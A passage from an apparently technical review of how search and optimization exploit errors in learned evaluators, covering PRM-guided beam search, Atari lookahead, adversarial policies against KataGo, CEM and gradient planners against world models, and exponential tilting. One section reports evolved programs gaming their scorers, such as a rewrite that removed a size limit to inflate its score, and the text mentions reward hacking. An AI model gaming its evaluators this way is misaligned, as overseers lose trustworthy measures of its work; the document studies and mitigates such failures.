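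*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports a similar reversal with two language models of 7 billion parameters. It measures coverage, the proportion of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. On school maths problems, with one solution per problem, PRM-guided beam search had coverage over 20 percentage points higher than ordinary sampling. Repeated sampling had overtaken beam search by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On competition problems, search guided by a value function lost its advantage at four solutions and trailed repeated sampling by about 20 points at 32.

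To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures they examined, the planner had a valid partial solution at some step but pruned every valid one. In the remaining failures, the language model had not produced a valid one. Generating more candidates per round didn't help, and sometimes made results worse, because the evaluator often failed to pick out the additional valid ones.

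The comparison favors repeated sampling in one respect, because coverage increases with variety and independent attempts vary more than solutions that share their first steps. A planner must still choose an answer, and repeated sampling doesn't solve that problem. The use of coverage may help to explain why Yu and colleagues found the largest losses on hard problems, where Snell and colleagues found that beam search helped most. Snell and colleagues measured whether the chosen answer was right. They also defined difficulty by the model's own success rate instead of the dataset's labels.

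In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) evaluated the chosen answers on 23 sets of maths problems. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and a process reward model (PRM) of the same size.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the PRM's score for the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping four partial solutions | 71.8–71.9% |
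| Greedy search, 6 samples per step | 71.6% |
| Greedy search, 20 samples per step | 71.2% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |

The differences among the first five rows are small, although greedy search was significantly worse than best-of-8. The tree searches generated considerably more text. Best-first search, which always continues the unfinished solution with the highest score anywhere in the tree, did far worse than the rest. For 79.8% of problems, at least one of eight ordinary samples was correct, so the language model often produced correct answers that the PRM did not rank first.

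The PRM's scores were also less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-8 in the table's first row and the version of MCTS in this experiment used only the final score. Greedy search used the scores to choose every step, including the early ones. A version of greedy search that kept sampling until a better score seemed unlikely to justify the extra computation did no better.

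How well the PRM suits the task seems to matter more than its size. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports beam searches on data-analysis tasks with two PRMs. As the search budget grew, accuracy with a 72-billion-parameter PRM built for maths went from 33.6% to 30.9% and then 32.4%. With a 4-billion-parameter PRM trained for data analysis, it rose from 35.3% to 38.0% and then 38.9%. The paper attributes the maths PRM's result to reward hacking, but a dip of under three points followed by a partial recovery is modest evidence for this.

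These budgets are small compared with the 60,000 candidates per question in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments. The studies show that beam search can lose its advantage early, but they don't measure how far true value would fall under much heavier search.

### Unfamiliar states

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, found that tree search can make an agent play much worse, even when the planner knows the exact consequences of its actions. They gave agents already trained to play Atari games a perfect copy of the game for looking ahead. The planner tried every sequence of actions up to a certain depth, added the rewards along the way to the agent's estimate of the final state's value, and chose the action that led to the highest total. In many games, scores fell, sometimes to the level of random play. The largest drops came from looking just one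 step ahead.

In one situation from the game Breakout, the ball was falling and the correct move was left. The agent's own estimates favored left, but with one step of lookahead the planner chose right, because the state after moving left had the lowest estimate. That low estimate was accurate, since the agent was about to lose in that state and had nearly always moved left in such situations during training. It had seldom seen the states that followed other moves, and it overrated them.

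The planner preferred unfamiliar states because the evaluator's errors were larger there. In the game Frostbite, which has 18 actions, Bellman errors (how much an estimate changes after one step of lookahead) were twice as large for other actions as for the agent's preferred action. Suppose all 18 actions are equally good and the errors are normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the preferred action and 2 for the others. On average, the preferred action's score is then correct, but the highest of the other 17 scores is too high by about 3.6. One-step search and the original agent chose the same action in only 2% of states in Frostbite and 18% in Breakout.

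The proposed correction subtracts this unfair advantage from the scores of all actions except the one the agent would normally take. With A actions, search depth d, and error standard deviations σₒ for the usual action and σₑ for the others, the advantage is roughly

√(2 log A) × (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d − 1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2.

The planner estimates both standard deviations from the Bellman errors and discounts the result for depth, because value estimates further in the future contribute less to the total. With this correction, scores rose steadily as the search went deeper. At depth four they were often more than double the original agent's, and about five times as high in the game BeamRider. In Asteroids, search without the correction worked equally well. Hallak and colleagues also multiplied the correction by a constant, for which they tried several values, so the correction's size did not come from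 theory alone.

Ordinary search worked without correction when agents used it throughout training. After two days on the same hardware, an agent trained with one-step search scored 2,093 in Asteroids, and one trained with four-step search scored 17,929. These agents had learned from the situations their searches led them into, so their estimates were less likely to fail there.

### Is there a maximum useful width?

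Two of the same researchers later led a similar analysis of language models. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, consider a pool of n candidate steps, of which one is right and the rest are wrong. The right candidate's true quality is higher by Δ, and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The highest of the wrong candidates' errors averages about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives what they call the maximum useful number of candidates:

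n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

The paper's beam search keeps k partial solutions and samples k continuations of each, so n is k² and the maximum useful width is the square root of n̂, rounded down. If Δ is twice σ, n̂ is about 8 and this maximum is 2. The paper predicts that wider searches will perform worse.

The mathematics does not support that prediction. At n̂, the best wrong candidate scores as high as the right one on average, but the right candidate is still more likely to come first than any single wrong one. If Δ is again twice σ, the right candidate comes first about 59% of the time among 16 candidates, which is double the supposed limit. A random pick would find it 6% of the time.

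The chance of success falls from about 71% with eight candidates to 59% with 16 because the model assumes only one right candidate in a pool of any size. If one candidate in eight is right instead, a pool of 16 contains two, and the top-scoring candidate is right about 81% of the time. With equal, independent normal errors and a fixed proportion of right candidates, a larger pool always improves the choice.

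Dalal and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they call their limit conservative and say that search may continue to help beyond it. Selection does harm only if the errors are larger for wrong candidates, as they were for unfamiliar actions in the Atari games, or systematically favor wrong candidates.

The paper's experiments used 5,975 questions in ten subjects to compare two ways of scoring steps. One used a PRM, and the other used perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns a text higher probability. Solutions with lower perplexity received higher scores. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

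| Language model | Scores | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

Wider search helped all three models when the PRM scored the steps, but not when perplexity did. The results don't test the formula, though, because nobody measured Δ and σ beforehand. If perplexity scores were pure noise, choosing by them would be choosing at random, and accuracy would stay the same, as it did for Qwen. If the declines for Llama and Mistral are real, perplexity must have favored wrong steps, perhaps because they were more predictable. But the declines may be partly chance, since they are only about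 1.5 and 1.2 times their standard errors if the runs were independent.

Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly without selection and incorrectly at width 4. The wrong solutions consistently had better perplexity scores than the right ones. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a search that selects for better scores will tend to find them whether its answer is right or wrong.

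### Mistakes that accumulate

Beam search cannot recover a partial solution it has pruned, so its risk of failure grows with the length of the solution. In their analysis of this risk, Joo and Klabjan call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the right answer. Once no partial solution in the beam is viable, the search has failed.

Suppose each step offers eight continuations, one of them viable, with the same scores as in the previous example. Greedy search picks the viable one 71% of the time at each step, so it stays on a viable path for all ten steps only about 3% of the time. A planner that keeps the best two retains the viable continuation 87% of the time at each step, and about 24% of the time over ten steps. Both do far better than choosing at random, which would succeed about once in a billion attempts, but they still fail on most problems of this length, even though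 the evaluator looks reasonably accurate at each step.

Joo and Klabjan prove lower bounds on the failure rate that have this structure. They also show why generating more candidates has mixed effects. A larger pool is more likely to contain a viable continuation, but it also contains more non-viable ones that might score well by chance. If the language model seldom produces viable steps, most of the additional candidates only increase the chance of choosing a non-viable one.

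Keeping several partial solutions offers less protection if they are nearly the same, because an evaluator that overrates one will probably overrate the others. Joo and Klabjan's planner therefore penalizes similarity by choosing the set with the highest total score minus B × √S. B reflects the likely size of the errors, and S is the sum of the similarities over all ordered pairs of members, including each member's similarity of 1 to itself. The penalty is 2B for two identical partial solutions (S = 4) and about 1.4B for two unrelated ones (S = 2). It equals the largest total error the set could have if similar partial solutions have similar errors. Without retraining, this rule improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and gave the best results in 14 of 16 settings.

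### When search reaches real outcomes

Looking further ahead can also correct an evaluator. A chess program that searches as far as checkmate no longer has to estimate who will win, and a planner that writes a complete program can run its tests. If a reliable check replaced the score of every finished plan in the 1,000-plan example, the plan that fooled the evaluator would receive its true value of −10. MCTS could then return to an earlier step and try another branch, but greedy search would already have discarded the other branches.

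Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best when the planner can reliably check finished solutions, as in programming and much of mathematics. They report typical gains of 10% to 40% over always writing the most probable next word. For open-ended writing without such a check, the gains are usually small, and more search can do harm if the evaluator is weak.

More search does not always help, even when leaf scores are accurate. In the 1980s, researchers studying minimax search, which assumes that each player will choose the move that is best for them, found artificial two-player games in which looking further ahead led to worse moves. This effect is called lookahead pathology. Later work linked it to many available moves, little similarity in value between nearby positions, and an evaluator that gives only a few distinct scores. It is not widespread in real games, but it occurs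 in some chess endgames and variants of the board game Kalah.

Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that MCTS can have the same problem. In their artificial games, every position is a win for one of the players. When a player has a winning move, each of the other moves has some probability of losing, which they call the critical rate. If this rate is 1, all the other moves lose.

The problem comes from averaging. Suppose the critical rate is 1, each turn offers ten moves, and the evaluator identifies every winning position correctly. Even so, the difference between the proportions of winning positions below a good move and below a losing move shrinks tenfold with each turn, to one in a thousand after three turns. If the search spreads its visits evenly, the averages for the two moves become almost equal. Minimax would still choose correctly from the same leaf scores, because it doesn't average in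 moves that a sensible opponent would avoid.

Their proof requires a search that explores far more evenly than normal, with an exploration constant c of at least 330 for a budget of 100 nodes. But in simulations with an imperfect evaluator, more search led to worse moves at much lower values of c. When the critical rate was 1, this happened with every setting they tried. At 0.9, it happened mostly with many available moves and heavy exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Between 40% and 50% of the chess positions they sampled had an estimated critical rate above 0.9, so unforgiving positions are common in a real game. Unlike in the artificial games, however, the critical rate in chess changes as play continues.

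Go programs show how much search can help with a specific error in a learned evaluator. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. The opponent was otherwise so weak that human amateurs could beat it.

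| KataGo's search per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 positions | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million positions | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million positions | 72% | 50 |

More search helped because KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately when it looked further ahead. But increasing the search from 4,096 to 10 million positions per move reduced the opponent's win rate by only a quarter, and searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In ordinary games, KataGo already plays much better than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move.

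This is a harsher test than most planners face, because the opponent deliberately steered the game towards positions that KataGo misjudged. Such positions are rare enough in ordinary play that apparently nobody had exploited the flaw since the program's release in 2019.

Correcting the evaluator worked better at first. KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions in which the trap was already under way. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. But a new version of the opponent, trained further, won 47% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when it searched 100,000. Wang and colleagues found that the new opponent still won by capturing a ring of stones, with slightly different tactics.

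## Optimizing a plan step by step against a learned world model

Best-of-n and tree search choose among options, such as a language model's drafts or the legal moves in a game. A robot's plan is a list of numbers, so a planner can instead keep adjusting the numbers until the predicted result is close to the goal. Each round starts from the previous round's numbers, so the final plan can be very different from the first.

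### How the planners revise a plan

The world models in this section convert a camera image into a list of features and predict how an action will change them. Applying the model to each action in turn gives a predicted final state. The predicted cost is usually the squared distance between that state and the features of a goal image.

Tian and colleagues study a version of the cross-entropy method (CEM) that draws 300 action sequences from a bell curve in each iteration, then refits the curve to the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. After 30 iterations, it returns the curve's mean as the plan.

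Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) instead averages the whole batch, weighting each sequence in proportion to exp(−cost / temperature), a rule that comes from treating planning as inference. A single sequence can therefore dominate the average. If 299 of 300 sequences have the same predicted cost and the other's is lower by ten times the temperature, that one gets nearly 99% of the weight. CEM would count it as one of the 30 survivors.

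Gradient descent revises a single sequence by taking small steps that lower the predicted cost:

a ← a − η ∇ₐ‖ẑ(a) − z_goal‖².

Here a is the action sequence, η is the step size, ẑ(a) is the predicted final state and z_goal is the goal's features. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write the predicted cost as the true cost minus the model's optimism ε(a). The direction of each step is then

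−∇C_pred = −∇C_true + ∇ε.

The first term improves the plan, and the second increases the model's error. Once the plan is about as good as small changes can make it, the second term causes most of the further changes to it.

CEM and MPPI don't use gradients, but they have the same weakness. They centre each new batch on the action sequences with the best predicted scores, some of which score well only because of the model's errors. World models predict less accurately away from the trajectories they were trained on, so the most overrated sequences tend to lie there, and repeated selection moves the batch towards them. Errors also build up within a plan because the model predicts each state from its previous prediction.

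CEM keeps a tenth of each batch, so one iteration can make a given sequence, on average, at most ten times as common among the sequences it keeps as in the batch. Over 30 iterations, this selection alone would be able to make a sequence up to 10³⁰ times as likely as at the start. Best-of-9,000 scores the same number of sequences but can make one at most 9,000 times as likely. Refitting the bell curve removes the 10³⁰ limit, because the new curve can favour sequences that were not in the batch.

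CEM samples plans from a bell curve that narrows as it moves. Suppose the predicted cost falls linearly along one direction. The best tenth of the sampled plans then lie about 1.76 standard deviations along it on average, with only 0.41 times the original spread. The steps shrink so quickly that the mean never moves more than about three of the original standard deviations, whereas gradient descent with a fixed step size would keep going. Real cost functions are not linear, so this only roughly explains why gradient planners might exploit a model more than CEM does.

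### Executing the plan after every iteration

Tian and colleagues tested whether CEM finds good plans and then abandons them by executing its current plan after every iteration, always from the same starting state. Their clearest case is Wall, a task in which an agent must go through a door between two rooms. The world model was DINO-WM, which uses features from a pretrained image network.

Success on Wall peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 iterations, success was 28%. Success declined much less with another model, LeWM, falling from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

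They also executed 50 candidates from single iterations on Wall to find out what CEM was selecting for. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20, only 44% did, so most of the predicted difference was model error.

CEM found a successful plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 Wall problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122, an adversarial rate of 52%. Wherever the earlier successful plan and the failing final plan could be compared, the final plan had the lower predicted cost.

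The rate overstates how much it would help to stop the search at a better time. CEM solved different problems at different iterations, and never more than about 83 at the same iteration, so stopping every search at the single best iteration would have solved about 25 more problems. A problem could also count as solved and then lost if its plan landed just inside the goal region at one iteration and just outside it at a later one.

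### CEM against MPPI

Tian and colleagues measured the adversarial rate for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner.

| World model | Task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 52% | 68% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM | Cube | 16% | 17% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | 7% | 7% |
| LeWM | Reacher | 47% | – |
| LeWM | PushT | 8% | – |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | 6% | – |
| DINO-WM | PushT | 0% | – |
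| DINO-WM | PointMaze | 0% | – |

MPPI lost more of its solutions than CEM on Wall with both world models, but the two planners were nearly equal on Cube and TwoRoom. MPPI's weighting might explain the difference, since one badly overrated plan can dominate its average. But both large gaps come from Wall, and one task is too little evidence to rank the planners in general. On TwoRoom, MPPI's final plans succeeded more often than CEM's, at 86% against 77%. The world model mattered more than the planner on Wall, where CEM's rate was 52% with DINO-WM and 14% with JEPA-WM.

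A planner can have a low adversarial rate and still fail often, because the rate doesn't count problems for which it never found a good plan. On PushT, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into position, CEM with JEPA-WM lost only 6% of its solutions, but its final plans failed on a third of the problems.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates search failures from scoring failures by using the planner's cost function to score a plan that is known to work. If that plan has a lower predicted cost than every plan CEM tried, the failure is a search failure. Otherwise it is a scoring failure, because the model predicts a lower cost for a plan that fails. On PushT, 29 of CEM's 34 failures with DINO-WM were search failures, as were 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM.

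On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the known solution never had a lower predicted cost than CEM's candidates. The cost function itself worked well on images of what really happened, separating successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but it scored only 0.54 on the model's predictions. Making the search four times larger lowered the true cost only where most failures were search failures, and the improvement was clear only for DINO-WM.

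If N candidate plans are fixed in advance and their errors have scale σ and are independent of the true costs, the true cost of the chosen plan exceeds the lowest available by at most 2σ√(2 log N) on average. For 9,000 candidates, that is about 8.5σ. An error that all candidates share does not count towards σ, since it leaves their ranking unchanged. The bound does not strictly apply to CEM, which chooses new candidates based on earlier selections that the errors have already influenced.

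The same search can involve both a search failure and an adversarial one. CEM may give up a working plan for an overrated one while also missing another working plan that the model rates even higher. Jia and colleagues could therefore class 19 of 25 failures on Wall as search failures even though Tian and colleagues found their highest adversarial rates there.

### Detecting and preventing bad plans

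Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores could detect bad plans before execution, and none worked well. For problems that CEM had already solved, they measured how well each score distinguished later plans that still worked from those that no longer did. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached only 0.56 and 0.63.

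These scores fail because the planner has already selected for a prediction that looks like success. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall, and for 95% on Cube, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. The combination of actions and states can take the model outside its training data even when each looks ordinary by itself.

Limiting every action to the range in the training data raised success on Wall from 39% to 52% and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where only 3% of actions were out of range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% and success fell from 64% to 61%. On TwoRoom, the adversarial rate fell from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, from 77% to 70%.

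The unusually high adversarial rate on Wall came from an inconsistency in the released training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both relationships, so it underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position, even though its error on held-out data was normal. CEM exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions cut the adversarial rate to 5%. Wall is still an example of exploitation, but its original rate is a poor guide to how often exploitation happens with clean data.

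As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose a round-trip check, which compares a plan's actions with the movements the model predicts. They train a small network on recorded data to infer the actions that lead from one state to the next. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the inferred and planned actions. If a plan calls for huge actions but the model predicts an ordinary movement, the mismatch increases the penalty.

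These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions lead to the same state, so the check compares only the sum of the five. On TwoRoom, a network given two consecutive states predicted this sum almost perfectly, but it did no better on the individual actions than guessing their average.

The table compares remedies for CEM on Wall, using the success rate of the final plan.

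| Remedy | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Limiting actions to the training range | 52% |
| Stopping at the best iteration | 56% |
| Penalizing disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Checking individual actions | 64% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Fine-tuning on corrected positions | 82% |

The check added at most 3.1% to CEM's planning time on Wall and Cube, and it raised CEM's success on Cube from 64% to 79%. It raised MPPI's success on Wall by more, from 24% to 55% with DINO-WM and from 56% to 94% with JEPA-WM. The gain was small on Reacher (37% to 41%), where the actions are joint torques whose effects aren't simply additive.

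The check did not significantly improve planners that already had a low adversarial rate, and could make them worse. With JEPA-WM on PushT, success fell from 67% to 52%. The planner also optimizes against the check. When CEM ran for 60 iterations on Wall instead of 30, its success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, which suggests that a longer search can find plans that satisfy both networks and still fail.

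### Replanning

Robots often execute only part of a plan, observe the result and plan again, which gives them a chance to recover from a bad plan. On Wall, the standard procedure also stops each search after 10 iterations, just before CEM's plans start to deteriorate. When allowed to plan a second time, CEM solved 88% of the problems without the round-trip check and 89% with it. These figures alone would not show that CEM's plans get worse in a longer search.

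Replanning did not solve the problem on Cube. CEM's success rose from 64% to only 70%, and adding the check raised it to 81%.

Replanning can make exploitation worse if each search starts from the previous solution, because the planner then spends more iterations on each action. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo et al., 2019), an early study, made this point and described planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In one of its examples, a gradient planner controlled a simulated chemical reactor by adjusting three valves. The model's forecast was far from what happened, and the plan exceeded the reactor's pressure limit.

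### Gradient planners

Boney and colleagues also compared CEM with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, on Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Adam's plans drove the simulator into unstable states and failed completely, while CEM achieved an average return of 10,955. They then penalized unfamiliar trajectories, using a network trained to remove noise from recorded trajectories. A large correction indicates that a trajectory is unlike the recorded data. With the penalty, Adam reached 12,796 and CEM 12,967.

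The penalty made no noticeable difference on Cartpole, a simple balancing task where the model was already accurate. With the penalty, an agent that was still learning stopped improving after about ten episodes, probably in part because the penalty discouraged it from trying anything new.

Liu and colleagues tracked a gradient planner's error during a search in 720 situations from a task where a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze. The plan's true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then levelled off, measuring 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7 over the search.

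In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found a growing gap of this kind on PointMaze for gradient descent but practically none for CEM. Tian and colleagues also found an adversarial rate of 0% for CEM on PointMaze, but CEM's apparent robustness there does not carry over to Wall.

For each recorded step, their remedy, adversarial world modeling, finds a small change to the state and action that greatly increases the world model's prediction error. It then trains the model to predict the original next state from the altered inputs. This makes the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions, leaving fewer places where a gradient planner can get stuck on a plan that scores well only under the model. The table gives success rates on 50 problems per task, with replanning after every model step.

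| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, adversarially trained model | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | 76% | 66% |

The gradient planner matched or beat CEM on all four tasks in about a tenth of the time. With only 50 problems per task, the smaller differences from CEM may be due to chance.

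Agrawal and colleagues also ran the gradient planner's plans in a simulator and trained the model on the results. This fills gaps in the data more directly, but it made no difference on PushT or Wall and raised success on PointMaze only to 88%. They conclude that more data alone will not fix gradient planning, though they tested only one pass through at most 6,000 new trajectories per task.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) changes the planner instead. Its method, GRASP, optimizes the intermediate states of a plan alongside the actions, and penalizes states that don't follow from the ones before. This avoids calculating gradients through a long chain of predictions, but it also gives the planner a new way to exploit the model's errors. A tiny change to a state, with no meaningful change in the scene, can make the model predict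 that the next state will be the goal.

GRASP therefore ignores the gradient with respect to the states that go into the model and uses only the gradient with respect to the actions. It also adds random noise to the states to help the search escape dead ends. Psenka and colleagues prove that if an objective ignores the state gradients entirely, its best plans are not guaranteed to obey the model's dynamics, so GRASP periodically runs ordinary gradient descent on the whole plan. With a 40-step plan on PushT, GRASP succeeded 59.0% of the time. Removing the periodic gradient descent reduced this to 1.6%, while keeping it but restoring the state gradients reduced success to 46.6%.

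CEM did slightly better than GRASP at 40 steps, with a success rate of 61.4%, but GRASP led on longer plans. At 60 steps, GRASP succeeded 26.2% of the time, against 16.4% for ordinary gradient descent and 7.2% for CEM. However, the paper measures success under the learned world model, so a plan that succeeds only because of the model's errors would still count. The results show that GRASP is better at finding plans that succeed under the model, but they don't show that more of those plans would work in the actual environment.

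### Choosing among plans without revising them

A world model can be useful for ranking ordinary plans even when it is unreliable for revising them. Liu and colleagues executed eight candidate plans from each of several sources in 300 situations and checked how often the model ranked the best of the eight first. It did so 12.0% of the time among plans optimized by gradient search, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing, and 27.0% of the time among action sequences from the training data.

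The recorded sequences were easier to rank but often unhelpful, because they weren't chosen with the goal in mind. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a generator on recorded trajectories to propose plans for a given goal. Picking the best-scoring of 100 proposals, without revising any, gave a true error of 20.2 in the 720 maze situations, lower than gradient search achieved at any point they measured.

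*Skill-JEPA* (2026) compares one-shot selection, which takes the best of the initial samples, with CEM and MPPI at the same budget of 9,000 model evaluations. When the planners searched over learned skills instead of raw actions, one-shot selection was the best or nearly the best method on three tasks with goals 80 steps away. It succeeded on 77% of problems on Cube, 76% on Reacher and 94% on Two-Rooms. As in best-of-n sampling with a language model, this result depends on a base distribution that already contains good plans. A planner that starts from random motor commands may need to revise them to find any plan that works.

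### Evolving programs against a scorer

Evolutionary program search applies the same kind of loop to computer code. A language model rewrites the better-scoring programs, a scorer tests the new versions, and the best ones are rewritten in the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran one such system, AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. It sometimes exploited loopholes in the scorer, such as a check that tested a condition at only a limited set of points when it had to hold everywhere. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that decide what to discard from a language model's working memory. One rewrite removed the size limit, so the program kept everything and received an artificially high score. The researchers then made the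 scorer reject any output that broke the limit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single program with an inflated score can be chosen for rewriting so often that its trick spreads through later generations. These scorers were mostly hand-written code, so the problem also affects evaluators that are not learned.

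## Planning as inference

The planners described so far favour whichever of their candidates score highest. Planning as inference instead assumes that a plan has succeeded and calculates how likely each plan is to be the one that succeeded, given how often the base distribution produces it and how well it scores. The planner then samples a plan according to these probabilities, so a high score makes a plan more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it.

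### Success as an observed event

Suppose that plan y succeeds with a probability proportional to exp(s(y)/T), where s(y) is its proxy score and T is the temperature. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each plan given success is

p\*(y) = p(y) × exp(s(y)/T) / Z,

where p(y) is the base probability and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is exponential tilting. A planner can sample from p\* exactly by drawing plans from the base distribution and accepting each with probability exp((s(y) − s_max)/T), where s_max is the highest possible score. If s_max is 10 and T is 1, it always accepts a plan that scores 10, but accepts a plan that scores 0 only about once in 22,000 tries.

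The same distribution also solves an optimization problem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that it maximizes

(average of s under q) − T × KL(q‖p),

which is the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the base distribution. To see why, rearrange the formula for p\* to get s(y) = T log Z + T log[p\*(y)/p(y)]. Substituting this into the objective gives

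T log Z − T × KL(q‖p\*).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals p\*, so p\* is the unique maximum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and sampling from the tilted distribution therefore have the same target, although only reinforcement learning changes the model's weights.

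Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They prefer the Bayesian view partly because it separates two kinds of failure. The target distribution can be wrong because the reward is wrong, or the algorithm can fail to approximate the target, and a better sampler corrects only the second failure.

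*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets the size of the penalty as a choice about how strongly the reward counts as evidence. The planner treats the reward as almost certainly true when the penalty is weak and makes only a modest update when it is strong.

### Large errors count exponentially

In the running example, 1 plan in 1,000 is a fooling plan that scores 10 but is worth −10. Tilting multiplies the total weight of the fooling plans by exp(10/T) and that of the correctly scored plans by exp(1/(2T²)). At temperature 1, the weights become 0.001 × 22,026 ≈ 22.0 and 0.999 × 1.65 ≈ 1.65, so the fooling plans get 93% of the probability.

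| Temperature | Chance of a fooling plan | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.60 | −0.72 |
| 1 | 93% | 9.37 | −9.23 |

The average true value never exceeds about 0.13, while best-of-n reaches about 1.7 in the same example. A temperature high enough to make plans that the evaluator wrongly scores highly rare is also too high to favour good plans by much.

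Tilting depends on the size of each error, whereas best-of-n uses only the ranking of the plans. If the fooling plans scored 3 instead of 10, the planner would choose one 1.2% of the time at temperature 1. If they scored 1,000, it would choose one almost every time, even at temperature 100. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature.

Tilting also puts no fixed limit on the density ratio. If one plan in a million were a fooling plan with a score of 10, tilting at temperature 1 would make it about 13,000 times more likely than under the base distribution. As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring plan, as with argmax. If the scores are heavy-tailed and have no upper limit, Z is infinite at every temperature and the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

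A small KL divergence from the base distribution doesn't prevent a planner from returning plans that fool the evaluator. At temperature 2, the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of 0.55 nats, slightly less than the 0.64 nats of best-of-4, yet it returns a fooling plan 12% of the time, compared with 0.4% for best-of-4. This happens because the tilted distribution has the highest average proxy score possible for its KL divergence, which helps when the scores are right but favors fooling plans when the highest scores are errors. Chi-squared regularization replaces the KL penalty with one that grows faster with the density ratio.

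A common approximation to tilting draws n candidates from the base distribution and picks one with probability proportional to exp(s/T). As in best-of-n, the density ratio is at most n. With 16 candidates at temperature 1, the planner returns a fooling plan at most 1.6% of the time, compared with 93% under exact tilting. Here, approximating the target less accurately gives better plans, much as beam search produced better translations than exact search.

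### Sampling compared with taking the mode

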